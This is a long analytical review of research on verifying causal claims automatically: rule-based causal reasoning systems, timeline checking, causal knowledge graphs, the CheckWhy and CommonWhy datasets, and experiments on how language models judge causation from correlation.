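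That verdict is right, but the triple omits the words "found him guilty". If the investigation had cleared him and he had retired anyway, worn out by the publicity, the system could have extracted the same triple. It would then have wrongly supported the claim that he fixed matches.

The cherry-picking rule has a similar weakness, because it can treat compatible causes or effects as conflicting. In the paper's example, one source says that testing a whole population for covid-19 would find hidden carriers, and another says that it would needlessly keep many people from work. Both could be real effects of the same policy. The rule would also count evidence that tropical moisture caused the Texas flood as conflicting with evidence that steep terrain caused it, since the two triples have the same relation but different subjects. Fact-checkers treated the two causes as parts of one explanation.

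### How often the verdicts were right

Rebboud and colleagues tested the system on the 1,759 AVeriTeC claims that passed their filter for event relations, and on 1,183 similarly filtered claims from FEVEROUS, a dataset with evidence from Wikipedia. They also assembled by hand a set of 86 claim-evidence pairs, confirming that one of the rules should apply to each. The scores below count abstentions as errors.

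| Test set | F1 with links from the database | F1 with links from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 86 hand-picked pairs | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| FEVEROUS | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The source of the links made almost no difference. On the hand-picked pairs, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.67 when given each claim with all its evidence. The researchers note that the model may have seen these claims during training. The 86 pairs come from only 60 different claims, so chance could account for part of the gap. Still, this set favored the rules, and models have improved a lot since 2024.

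Always answering "refuted" would be right for 61 percent of the AVeriTeC claims, and always answering "supported" would be right for 60 percent of the FEVEROUS claims. Whether the system does better than this depends on how the researchers averaged its F1 scores, which they do not explain. F1 can be computed over all claims together, or separately for each verdict and then averaged, so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Only GPT-4o mini's score is labeled "macro", which means the second method.

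| Test set | The system | Constant answer, all claims together | Constant answer, averaged over verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| FEVEROUS | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

If the system's scores are averages over verdicts, it does a little better on AVeriTeC than a baseline that always gives the same verdict, and clearly better on FEVEROUS. If they are calculated over all claims together, it does far worse than the baseline on both datasets.

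The paper also reports a more lenient score, in which "recall" is the share of claims on which the system gives any verdict. This raises the system's F1 to between 0.40 and 0.43 on AVeriTeC and to 0.56 on FEVEROUS. About half of its verdicts were wrong, with precision between 0.47 and 0.52, although the researchers conclude that it tends to be accurate when it answers. A system that always answered "refuted" would score about 0.75 on AVeriTeC by the lenient measure, because it would never abstain.

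The FEVEROUS figures are also hard to reconcile. The system answered 62 percent of the claims with a precision of 0.52, so it should have been right on 0.62 × 0.52, or 32 percent, of all claims, but the reported recall is 0.44. Averaging recall over the two verdicts might explain the gap if the researchers averaged precision too. If 0.52 is instead the share of answers that were right, the average recall could be at most about 0.40, which is too low to explain the reported figure.

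Most of the system's verdicts on AVeriTeC probably came from rules that did not apply to the claim. To build the hand-picked set, the researchers read 765 random AVeriTeC claims and found a pattern suited to the rules in only 60, or 8 percent. Filtering would have raised that share, but hardly above 14 percent of the 1,759 filtered claims. Yet the system gave verdicts on 35 to 37 percent of those claims.

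### How a missing link gets through

Under the misalignment rule, the system refutes a claim when the evidence contains an opposite relation. This suits wrong-sign errors, where the supposed cause prevents the effect. It is less suited to missing-link errors, where the supposed cause does not affect the outcome, because the evidence seldom contains a "prevent" relation. For example, Full Fact answered the claim that 5G put Leicester back into lockdown by naming other cities that had 5G and no new lockdown. That evidence contains no "prevent" relation, so the system can at best abstain.

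Sometimes a source denies the causal link outright, as in "5G does not cause infertility". FARO has a "does not cause" relation, which appears in two of the failures the paper discusses. But it is not among the four relations the extractor learned, and the misalignment rule as described does not mention it. Even a system that handled this relation well would detect a false link only if someone had already denied that link in writing.

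The rules can also support a claim when the evidence doesn't link the claimed cause to the effect. Suppose the claim is "Cloud seeding caused the Texas flood" and the evidence is "Heavy rain made the Guadalupe River surge". The extractor returns (heavy rain, cause, surge), and the similarity score matches the surge to the flood. The system then prompts its language model for the relation between cloud seeding and heavy rain. "Cause" would be a reasonable output, because seeding is an established way to increase rainfall. This would complete a chain of the same form as in the sumo example, so the verdict would be "supported".

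The mistake is to conclude that seeding caused the flood because seeding can increase rain. The seeded clouds broke up about 36 hours before the flood emergency, but the language model could not have taken that into account because its prompt contained only two short phrases, without a date or a place. Rebboud and colleagues plan, among other improvements, to add a time and place to each event, which would at least make the gap visible.

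### When a chain of causes breaks

Every chain in the system depends on causation being transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Rebboud and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute this, but adopt what they consider the prevailing view. In the best-known counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused him to survive.

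In the system's terms, this argument has exactly the same form as the one about the vaccine:

- The vaccine causes an immune response, which prevents infection, so the vaccine prevents infection.
- The boulder causes the hiker to duck, which prevents his death, so the boulder prevents his death.

A rule that uses only the labels "cause" and "prevent" has to accept both the vaccine and boulder examples or reject both. The examples differ in what would have happened otherwise: the person would still have faced the virus without the vaccine, but the hiker would have been in no danger without the boulder.

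*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) describes a program that had this problem. It traced causes backwards one step at a time and named the boulder as the cause of the hiker's survival. The paper's solution was to mark ducking as an action and have the program stop tracing when it reached an action. That works for the hiker, but it would be a bad rule for political claims. If a tax rise leads companies to dismiss workers, the program would stop at the companies' decision and never reach the tax.

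*Why so? or Why no?* (2009) gives a more useful condition in its formal model, where a chain holds if the original cause can reach the effect only through the middle event. The boulder example fails this condition because the boulder affects the hiker's survival in two ways, by threatening to kill him and by prompting him to duck. To apply the condition, a fact-checking system would need information about every route from the cause to the effect, including any that the evidence leaves out.

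Philosophers disagree about what the hiker example shows. Hitchcock (2001) takes such cases as reason to give up transitivity. Lewis defended transitivity, arguing that the boulder was a cause of the hiker's survival and that people deny this because boulders *generally* kill hikers, which is irrelevant to what this boulder did. A fact-checker doesn't have to settle the argument. Covid-19 led companies to develop vaccines, and the vaccines saved lives, but rating "Covid-19 saved lives" as true would mislead nearly everyone who read it.

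The two sides agree on many ordinary chains. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) notes that even philosophers who reject transitivity in general accept it for simple chains in which the final effect would not have happened without the first cause. A system could therefore check at the end of each chain whether the effect would have happened anyway. This check would handle the boulder example. For the Texas claim, the system would also have to look for evidence about that particular storm.

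The rule that turns two "prevent" relations into "cause" is riskier than a simple chain. For example, a vaccine might prevent an illness that would have prevented someone from attending a wedding. The vaccine would not cause that person to attend, since they may not even have been invited. At most it would remove an obstacle, so "enable" would be a better label. *Causes and Explanations* reports Hall's suggestion that the word "cause" covers two ideas. In one, an event helps to produce another, as a burning fuse sets off a bomb. In the other, the later event merely depends on the earlier one. Links of the first kind can be chained, but links of the second kind can't always be. Double prevention is of the second kind, yet the system labels it "cause" and then builds further chains on it.

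Causal chains can also fail when a system matches events too loosely. In an example by Douglas Ehring, someone throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame and the purple flame caused the ignition, but the salts did not cause the ignition, because a flame of any colour would have done the same. One common reply is that the argument uses "purple flame" for two different things, the colour and the fire. A person can spot this switch, but a system that treats any two events with a similarity score above 0.54 as the same is likely to make it often.

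### One thing can both cause and prevent

The system refutes claims using FARO's rule that an event cannot both cause and prevent the same outcome. But both relations can hold in the paper's example of daily exercise and muscle fatigue, because a hard run tires the legs the next day while months of running make them tire less easily. The system could distinguish these effects only if it kept "next day" and "chronic" as part of the events, but its matching is designed to overlook differences in wording.

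One event can both cause and prevent the same outcome. AstraZeneca's covid-19 vaccine very rarely caused blood clots, but it also prevented clots by preventing covid-19, which can cause them. Given a claim that the vaccine caused clots and evidence that it prevented them, the system would find a contradiction and refute the claim, even though it is true.

The way the extractor divides a sentence can also reverse a verdict. In the paper's analysis of the exercise example, one event is "Prevents muscle fatigue", and the relation leading to it is also "prevent". Read literally, this means that exercise prevents the prevention of fatigue. The rule for double negatives would then change the relation to "cause", and the evidence would appear to support the claim.

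### The failures the researchers report

Rebboud and colleagues discuss two kinds of failure in detail. In one case, the claim was that 5G causes infertility, and the evidence was that non-ionising radiation does not. The system failed to connect them because it had no information that 5G signals are a kind of non-ionising radiation. The researchers propose adding a source of knowledge about categories, which is sound because a statement about all non-ionising radiation applies to 5G. The system would still have to avoid reasoning in the other direction, since something true of 5G may be false of other radiation.

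They attribute their other example to double negation. They reduce the claim to the idea that drinking water is meant to protect against covid-19, and the evidence to the statement that being hydrated does not cause coronavirus infection. They consider the two logically equivalent and say the system failed to detect this. The two are not equivalent, because something that does not cause infection, such as wearing a hat, may still offer no protection against it. In FARO itself, "prevent" implies "does not cause", but not the reverse. A system changed to treat the two as equivalent would begin accepting useless remedies because they are harmless.

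### Whether the explanations help anyone

Rebboud and colleagues respond to the low scores by saying that the system is valuable for the justifications it gives, and that accuracy was not the main aim. They suggest running it alongside a more accurate model whose reasoning is hidden. On their project page, they likewise call it "an interpretable layer alongside verdict prediction".

Showing the steps could help some readers catch errors. In the Texas example, the system would print the step "cloud seeding caused heavy rain". A reader who knew about the seeding flight might ask whether that rain was the same rain the claim describes. The label "supported" alone would not show them that step. However, a hurried reader might find a chain of causes more convincing than a label alone, even if one of the steps was wrong.

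The paper reports no test with users, so it is unclear which effect is stronger. An experiment could measure this by giving some fact-checkers only the verdicts and others the verdicts with their chains, then counting how many wrong verdicts each group accepted. *Show me the evidence* (2026) evaluates a different kind of explanation in AI-supported fact-checking. A model identifies the phrases in the claim and the evidence that most affected its certainty, but does not build a causal chain.

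### Comparing timelines

*ChronoFact* (Barik, Hsu and Lee, 2024) checks the order of events but not whether one caused another. Its premise is that a claim can be false even if every event in it happened, because the order is wrong. One example is the claim that Yossi Yona, an Israeli academic, became a professor at Ben-Gurion University before he joined the Left Camp of Israel party. He did both, but he joined the party while he was still at university. An earlier system by the same group checked each event separately and marked the claim "supported", whereas ChronoFact refuted it.

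ChronoFact retrieves sentences from a source such as Wikipedia and extracts the events and any dates. It scores how relevant each event in the evidence is to each event in the claim by comparing their words, overall meaning and dates. One component then checks whether the evidence supports each event in the claim. To check the order of events, an OpenAI GPT model sorts the most relevant events from the evidence chronologically, and another component checks whether this sequence agrees with the claim's. A final component combines the results into a verdict.

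During training, a logical rule keeps that verdict consistent with its parts. A claim is supported only if the evidence supports every event and also their order. A single refuted event, or a wrong order, is enough to refute the claim. Since the judgements are probabilities, Barik and colleagues express the rule as

P(supported) = the lowest probability of support among the events and the order

P(refuted) = the highest probability of refutation among them

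and assign whatever remains to "not enough evidence". Suppose that the system gives three events probabilities of support of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, but gives their order only 0.30, with 0.70 for refutation. The rule yields 0.30 for "supported" and 0.70 for "refuted". An average of the four probabilities of support would have been 0.74, and the false order would have gone unnoticed.

To train and test the system, the researchers generated more than 47,000 claims from dated facts in Wikidata, a public database. A GPT model turned three to five facts about one person or thing into sentences, and the researchers joined these in the right order for supported claims and rearranged them for refuted ones. Two people checked 500 of the claims and agreed with about 97 percent of the labels. The table shows F1 scores averaged over verdicts and includes a version of ChronoFact without the part that judges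 order.

| Test set | ChronoFact | Without the order check | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoClaims (generated from Wikidata) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| T-FEVER (mostly single-event claims) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| T-FEVEROUS (up to three events) | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| T-QuanTemp (real-world claims) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

ChronoFact's large lead on the generated claims comes partly from training, because it was trained on 40,000 claims made in the same way and GPT-4o was not. On the real-world claims, which are a better guide to fact-checking, ChronoFact beats GPT-4o by about 13 points, but removing the order check lowers its score by only a little more than one point. Most of that lead must therefore come from something other than comparing timelines, probably training on similar claims.

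Barik and colleagues also examined 50 of ChronoFact's mistakes on the generated claims. In 82 percent of them, the claim gave the time only implicitly, through words such as "thereafter". Causal claims often leave the time implicit too, because people who say that one thing led to another rarely give both dates.

A timeline can show that an effect came before its supposed cause, like the rash that a doctor had noted a week before the vaccination, but not that an earlier event didn't cause a later one. The Texas seeding did come before the flood, so a claim that placed them in that order would pass a timeline check. Fact-checkers rejected the claim that the seeding caused the flood because the gap was far too long for that. ChronoFact checks the order of events but not whether the time between them fits how quickly the cause should act.

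Its logical rule could still help in a causal system. If the causal link had its own probability, a claim with a doubtful link would score no higher than that link, even if both events were well documented. For example, if each event scored 0.95 and the link scored 0.20, the claim would score 0.20. The method of generating claims could also be adapted to join real events with false causal links instead of putting them in a false order. The difficult part would be scoring the link reliably.

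### Looking up causes in a graph

Such a score might come from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a network. *DARE* (2026) defines a knowledge graph as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of triples that connect the entities. It describes a system that checks claims against these graphs by collecting every triple that includes an entity in the claim, then using a language model to keep the triples relevant to the claim. In a *causal* knowledge graph, the triples record what causes what, so a path through the graph is a possible explanation.

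Tan, Desai and Sengamedu (2024) applied this idea to verification in *Enhancing Fact Verification with Causal Knowledge Graphs and Transformer-Based Retrieval for Deductive Reasoning*. Their system retrieves the relevant parts of a causal graph and uses a language model to reason from causes to conclusions. Rebboud and colleagues describe the method as using causal graphs and counterfactual reasoning, but object that it handles only direct causality and leaves out relations such as "prevent" and "enable". This limits its use for claims about vaccines or safety rules, whose purpose is prevention. However, the four-relation system scored too poorly to show that adding relations makes verdicts more accurate.

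Missing links are a more serious problem for graphs. A graph may contain no path from 5G to infertility because researchers have ruled out a connection, because nobody has studied it, or because whoever built the graph left it out. *DARE* allows only two verdicts, "supported" and "refuted", so a system of that kind has to choose one even when the graph contains no path. If it treats a missing path as refutation, it will correctly reject 5G rumours, but it will also reject true links that are too new to be in the graph, such as the one between RotaShield and bowel obstruction in 1998.

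Even when a graph does contain a path between two events, the path can show only that one could cause the other, not that it did, because graphs mostly store general knowledge, such as that cloud seeding increases rain. *KG-CRAFT*, by Lourenço, Paes and colleagues, is more promising for such claims because it builds its graph from the claim and the reports associated with it. The system uses the graph to write contrastive questions, which guide a language model in condensing the reports before it gives a verdict. The method is not specifically for causal claims, but contrastive questions suit them well. For the Leicester claim, a good question would be why Leicester went back into lockdown when Hull, which also had 5G, did not.

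## Tests on the steps between a cause and its effect

A chain of causes can satisfy the rules that Rebboud and colleagues wrote for comparing events even if one step is false. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built the *CHECKWHY* dataset to test whether a system can follow such a chain and decide whether it supports the causal link in a claim. They built it because earlier datasets mostly cover questions of who, what, when and where. One of their examples is the claim that John Lennon was born before the astronaut who drank the first coffee in space. Checking it takes several steps, but a system only has to identify the astronaut and compare two birth dates.

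Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, later found much the same in nine other datasets. Most examples only required a system to match the claim to a passage, and at most about 0.9 percent of the examples in any dataset needed step-by-step checking. They analysed only the 79 percent of examples that GPT-4o mini had labelled correctly, which probably left out some of the hardest.

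### Why Roman coins lost their silver

One claim in CheckWhy is that military crises reduced the purity of the denarius, a Roman silver coin. The two events are too far apart for a reader to see the connection directly, so the evidence has to fill in the steps:

1. Military crises disrupted trade and raised government spending, which led to a financial crisis.
2. The state responded to the financial crisis by issuing more currency.
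3. Issuing more currency reduced the silver in each coin.

The third step is the weakest. Si and colleagues justify it by saying that Roman law protected the right to mint money, but that right does not explain why the coins became less pure. The step also holds only if the supply of silver lagged behind the number of coins. If a mint strikes 25 percent more coins from the same silver, each coin contains 20 percent less. Even with that premise, the chain shows only that military crises could have reduced the purity. To show that they did, a historian would need coins that can be dated and tested for silver, and some record of how many the mints struck.

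Si and colleagues call such a set of connected statements an argument structure. It is a tree with the claim at its root and the evidence on its branches. Its arrows run from the most basic evidence towards the claim. Si and colleagues start from four ways of joining statements that logicians had already described. The Roman example can illustrate these four ways.

| Form | How the statements connect | Roman example |
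|---|---|---|
| Serial | One statement leads to another | A financial crisis leads the state to issue more currency |
| Linked | Several statements support a conclusion only together | The state mints more coins, and silver is scarce, so each coin contains less silver |
| Convergent | Several statements each support a conclusion separately | Trade collapsed, and spending rose, so the state ran short of money |
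| Divergent | One statement supports several conclusions | War disrupts trade, and it also raises spending |

CheckWhy merges linked arguments, whose premises work only together, and convergent arguments, whose premises each support the conclusion separately, into one type because the difference is hard to spot. A fact-checker who disproves one premise therefore can't tell from the type whether the rest of the argument still holds. For example, if trade did not collapse, the rise in spending could still explain the financial crisis, but if silver was plentiful, the argument about purity fails.

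The arrows also represent kinds of reasoning other than cause and effect. In the 50 structures Si and colleagues examined, only 36 percent of the steps involved one event leading to another. The rest applied a rule or a known property, generalised from observations, or combined facts in sequence, such as concluding that Rome had a rainstorm because the capital of Italy had one.

### How GPT-4 and a team of students built CheckWhy

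The claims come from WikiWhy, a 2022 dataset of 9,406 questions with answers and explanations, such as why thousands of people evacuated from north-eastern China (a typhoon had caused flooding). Si and colleagues kept 7,403 cause-effect pairs that formed complete sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned each pair into a claim, and the researchers then assembled evidence for three verdicts:

- For "supports", GPT-4 reasoned step by step from the cause to the effect, using WikiWhy's explanation as a guide.
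- For "refutes", GPT-4 first wrote an opposite effect, then reasoned from the original cause to that.
- For "not enough info", the researchers deleted some of the evidence or mixed supporting evidence with refuting evidence.

Each item also includes 8 to 12 distractors, which are statements from elsewhere in the dataset that resemble the claim but don't belong to the argument.

Thirteen students who had passed a test checked the results. Nine edited the text and the structures, and four decided which items to keep. Each item took 15 minutes on average. In one example, the claim is that an ancient lake made the land around South Jordan flat. GPT-4's last piece of evidence, that the lake bed "is the primary reason for South Jordan's flatness", only repeats the claim. The students' structure ends instead with the compacted sediment forming a flat landscape, and adds a step that applies the general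 facts about dried-up lakes to South Jordan.

After filtering, 6,532 claims had evidence for all three verdicts, giving 19,596 items in three equal classes. Because every claim appears once with each verdict, a model cannot predict the verdict from the claim alone. A program that always gave the same verdict would score 33 percent with three verdicts and 50 percent with two. Si and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper Award for the work at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

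### How the models of 2023 scored

Si and colleagues set four tasks, the first in two versions. In the table, "basic evidence" means the statements at the ends of the branches plus the distractors, without the intermediate steps. The trained models are small and learned from thousands of CheckWhy items, while GPT-4 had only a few worked examples in its prompt.

| What the model received | What it had to produce | Best trained model | GPT-4 |
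|---|---|---|---|
| Basic evidence | One of three verdicts | 73.3% (BERT) | 49.6% |
| Basic evidence | One of two verdicts | 78.9% (Transformer-XH) | 62.5% |
| Basic evidence and the argument structure | One of two verdicts | 90.4% (Transformer-XH) | 72.8% |
| All the evidence, unconnected | One of two verdicts and a structure | 86.6% (CodeT5+) | 72.5% |
| Basic evidence | One of two verdicts and a structure | 72.6% (CodeT5+) | 57.0% |

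Every model did better on two verdicts when it received the structure, and Si and colleagues conclude that structure is important for checking causal claims. But a structure contains the intermediate statements as well as the arrows between them, and the fourth row suggests that most of the improvement came from the statements. There the models received all the statements and had to draw the arrows themselves. GPT-4 scored 72.5 percent, almost the same as with the arrows supplied, while CodeT5+ scored 86.6 percent without them and 79.3 percent with them. The models evidently didn't need to be given the arrows, though drawing the arrows themselves may have helped them reason.

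GPT-4 probably made most of its errors on one of the two verdicts. When a test has equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, a model that is equally accurate on both has an accuracy equal to its F1 averaged over the two verdicts. The trained models' scores on the structure task fit this pattern, but GPT-4 had an accuracy of 72.8 percent and an F1 of 71.0, which implies that it was right on about 98 percent of claims with one verdict and 48 percent of those with the other. The paper does not break the score down by verdict, but GPT-4 more likely favoured "supports", because the causal links come from Wikipedia and most of them are presumably true. A model that relied on its training data would label them "supports" even when the evidence provided contradicted them.

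Longer arguments were harder. In the last task, CodeT5, the predecessor of CodeT5+, was right on 80 percent of items with one reasoning step, 69 percent of those with three and 65 percent of those with five.

Adding steps to a model's own reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested a Qwen model on claims that need several pieces of evidence. Its accuracy rose as its reasoning chain got longer, then fell beyond a certain length. They responded by training models with a reward for using more evidence and fewer intermediate conclusions. Despite the title, their method doesn't test causal claims. The arrows in their graphs link pieces of evidence to the conclusions that depend on them.

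### Whether the generated structures made sense

Three graduate students rated a sample of the models' structures. When the models had all the evidence, the raters judged 62 percent of GPT-4's structures and 62.5 percent of CodeT5+'s logically coherent. They preferred GPT-4's structure to the reference in 22 percent of cases, preferred the reference in 38 percent, and had no preference in the rest. They preferred CodeT5+'s structure in 7.5 percent of cases and the reference in 52.5 percent. The paper reports a sample size of 50, but these percentages fit samples of 37 structures for GPT-4 and 40 for CodeT5+, so the margin of error on each percentage is around 15 points.

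With only the basic evidence, the models had to write the intermediate steps themselves. The raters found 58 percent of GPT-4's structures and 59.5 percent of CodeT5+'s coherent, but they preferred the reference about 60 percent of the time.

The automatic scores for this task are much lower. At most 2.5 percent of a model's arrows matched the reference exactly, because a match required identical wording. CodeT5+ scored 75.7 out of 100 on a softer measure of similarity, but this measure still compared each structure with a single reference, and a causal claim can have more than one good argument for or against it. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tries to avoid this problem. When a model's reasoning differs from a person's, an evaluator judges whether it is relevant to the claim and sufficient to show that the claim is incorrect. But the evaluator must assume that the individual statements are valid,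 so an argument built on an invented fact could pass.

### Where scores stand now

Nobody appears to have published CheckWhy results for models released in 2025 or 2026. The GPT-4 version in the table dates from November 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Its score of 72.8 percent therefore doesn't indicate how a current model would do, and the small trained models may well have lost their lead. Even in 2024, that lead came partly from training on thousands of items made in the same way as the test items.

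### Labels that follow the evidence

A CheckWhy label is based on what the supplied evidence implies, and that evidence may be false. The first task's prompt to GPT-4 included the instruction "No need to focus on whether the given evidence is correct". Si and colleagues acknowledge that a label may not match the real world and suggest that conflicts between the evidence and a language model's own knowledge may explain some of the low scores.

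This is a reasonable way to test whether a system reads its evidence. A system that ignores its evidence can't correct errors in what it memorised, and is useless for checking claims about events after its training. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026) likewise forbids the model to fill gaps with memorised knowledge. But a fact-checker also has to notice when the evidence is wrong. Given fabricated evidence that an ancient lake had left South Jordan mountainous, a good fact-checker would look for another source, but CheckWhy would mark that fact-checker wrong for not answering "refutes".

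Reporting accuracy separately for supported and refuted items would show how much a model relies on its own knowledge instead of the evidence. It is probably doing so if its errors are mostly on refuted items whose claims are true in reality. If it makes as many errors on supported items, it is more likely to be misreading the evidence.

### Refuting a claim by reaching the opposite effect

CheckWhy's method of refutation, like the misalignment rule of Rebboud and colleagues, depends on an opposite effect, so it is poorly suited to missing-link errors. To refute the claim that 5G put Leicester back into lockdown, GPT-4 would have to argue that 5G kept Leicester out of lockdown. Full Fact's comparison with other cities gives no reason to believe that.

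Some of the opposites may not be real opposites. The prompt that asks GPT-4 to write them includes an example about the Power Rangers films, in which a sequel changes from "unlikely" to "still possible", but both can be true. This example could lead GPT-4 to write similar pairs, though the students' checks should have removed some of them.

The "not enough info" items come closer to a missing link, because deleting evidence can leave a gap between the cause and the effect. But the correct answer for those items is that the argument is incomplete, not that the events are unconnected. Other items in this class mix evidence for and against the claim, which AVeriTeC would label "conflicting evidence".

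A better test would pair real events that have no causal link, as in the claim that cloud seeding caused the Texas flood, and give the model the kind of evidence fact-checkers used to reject that claim. It would also have to let the model answer that no causal chain connects the events.

Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, show why the option to answer "none" is important. They took 276 cause-effect pairs from Reddit and X posts by people on both sides of the climate debate, and prompted nine language models for "all possible causal chains" between each cause and its effect, without offering that option. The models produced 16,230 chains, which human evaluators found logically coherent. When asked about the individual links in its own chains, each model usually classified them as causal,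 but Allein and colleagues concluded that these judgements rested mainly on association. A coherent chain from a language model is therefore weak evidence for a causal claim, since the model might have written an equally coherent one for a false claim.

### Whether trained models learned GPT-4's habits

GPT-4 drafted both the supporting and the refuting evidence, but from different instructions. If the two sets of drafts differ in tone or vocabulary, a trained model could learn those differences and score well without following the argument. The students' editing may not have removed them. In the South Jordan example, the students left two of GPT-4's five sentences unchanged and only lightly altered two more.

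Si and colleagues report no test for this, but a simple one would be to hide the claim and train a model on the evidence alone. Without the claim, the model can't determine whether the evidence supports or refutes it, so accuracy well above 50 percent would suggest that the evidence contains patterns that correlate with the correct label. A second test would replace GPT-4's evidence with evidence written by people and measure how much the trained models' scores fell.

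A model may also be able to recognise many of the "not enough info" items simply by their length. Supported and refuted items have an average of 13.7 pieces of evidence, while the average for the whole dataset is 11.1. If the paper counts evidence the same way in both figures, the "not enough info" items have an average of only about 6 (3 × 11.1 − 2 × 13.7 = 5.9). But each of these items was meant to receive 8 to 12 distractors, so the averages of 13.7 and 11.1 may not be comparable.

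One result also suggests that the third class, "not enough info", was easy. CodeT5+ was right 65.6 percent of the time when choosing between "supports" and "refutes" but 72.8 percent when choosing among all three verdicts, although an extra option normally makes a task harder. Unless the larger training set made it better at telling "supports" from "refutes", it must have labelled at least 87 percent of the "not enough info" items correctly.

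### CommonWhy asks for a reason

*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026), the newest large dataset of "why" questions, has 15,000 questions that test a different ability, naming the cause of a given effect. One question is why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. The listed answers are that An is not a South Korean citizen, that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979, and that Choi did not become president through a public election.

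Toroghi and colleagues designed CommonWhy partly because models can often answer WikiWhy's questions by finding or remembering the Wikipedia sentences they come from, which contain phrases such as "because" or "due to". GPT-5.1 generated general rules, such as when a traveller needs no visa, and two people checked them. The researchers then filled in the rules with real people, places and events from Wikidata, and two annotators looked for further valid answers.

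A model's answer counts as correct if GPT-4o judges it logically equivalent to any answer on the list. The table shows the results for well-known and more obscure subjects.

| Model | Correct, well-known subjects | Correct, obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% |

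The true scores may be somewhat higher. The annotators kept an additional answer only if both had thought of it, so their list could lack a valid reason that a model gave. But even answers judged correct often contained invented facts, especially about obscure subjects. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

Similar wording to the listed answers was again a poor sign that an answer was correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on every measure of similar wording, but o3 and GPT-5.1 were correct more often.

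These scores do not measure how well a model would check a causal claim. Every question in CommonWhy assumes that the effect is real and has a cause, so a model never has to reject a false link. Many of the answers are legal or logical reasons rather than events that caused the effect. In An's case, each of the three reasons is enough to rule out the vote, so removing any one would not change the outcome. All three would therefore fail the counterfactual test for causes, although each is a good answer to the question.

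## Experiments on whether language models tell causation from coincidence

Unlike CommonWhy, a task that psychologists have long used can have "no effect" as its right answer. In a contingency judgement task, people see a series of cases, such as patients who did or did not take a drug and did or did not recover, and then rate how well the drug works. The usual measure of what the cases show is the rate of the outcome with the cause minus the rate without it:

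ΔP = P(outcome with the cause) − P(outcome without the cause)

Suppose that 30 of 40 treated patients recover, and so do 15 of 20 untreated ones.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Did not take it | 15 | 5 | 75% |

The difference is 30/40 − 15/20 = 0. Thirty patients recovered after treatment, twice as many as recovered without it, but only because twice as many patients took the drug. A list of deaths after vaccination misleads in the same way. With only 60 patients, though, chance alone could shift the difference by more than 20 percentage points in either direction, so the drug could still have a modest benefit.

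Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three language models 1,000 cases in which a treatment made no difference. Each case listed between 20 and 100 patients. The researchers told each model that it was a doctor or a medical researcher and instructed it to rate the treatment with only a number, from 0 (did not work) through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 (totally effective).

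| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

People doing this task also tend to see effects that aren't there. But Carro and colleagues did not test people, and they considered earlier human experiments too different for a fair comparison, so these ratings don't show whether the models are more prone to this error than people are.

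Some of the treatments and diseases were invented, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn". The models rated the invented treatments at least as highly as real ones. These ratings can't have come from memorized claims that Glimber works, although the models may have learned a general tendency to rate medicines as effective.

The set-up probably made the models look worse than they are, because they could not write out the division or answer that there was too little evidence. In the example that Carro and colleagues print in full, 26 patients took the medicine and 6 did not, and half of each group recovered. Their summary gives 80 percent for both groups, which must be a mistake. With only six untreated patients, a careful doctor would want to say "I can't tell". Carro and colleagues also warn that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale.

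A bigger gap is that every treatment in the dataset was useless, so the results do not show whether GPT-4o mini used the data when it rated a useless drug at 76. A rating of 95 for an effective drug would mean that the model used the data but was poorly calibrated, while another 76 would mean that it ignored the data.

### What follows from a correlation

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Corr2Cause, a dataset that labels variables with letters instead of naming real things such as doctors and drugs. The model must decide whether a causal conclusion necessarily follows from the correlations among the variables. In one item, roughly, A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other in a closed system of three variables, and the model must decide whether it follows that A directly causes C.

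It does, given three assumptions:

- The system is closed, so no outside factor affects two of the variables.
- Causes never run in a circle.
- Variables are never independent merely because two effects happen to cancel out exactly. Statisticians call this faithfulness.

The reasoning then takes three steps.

1. A and C correlate. Nothing outside the system can explain this, and neither can B, which is independent of A. So one of A and C must directly cause the other, and the same goes for B and C.
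2. If C caused A, then A and B would correlate, whether C also caused B or B caused C.
3. So A causes C.

For example, a lawn (C) gets wet from both rain (B) and a sprinkler on a timer (A). Knowing that the sprinkler ran doesn't help predict whether it rained.

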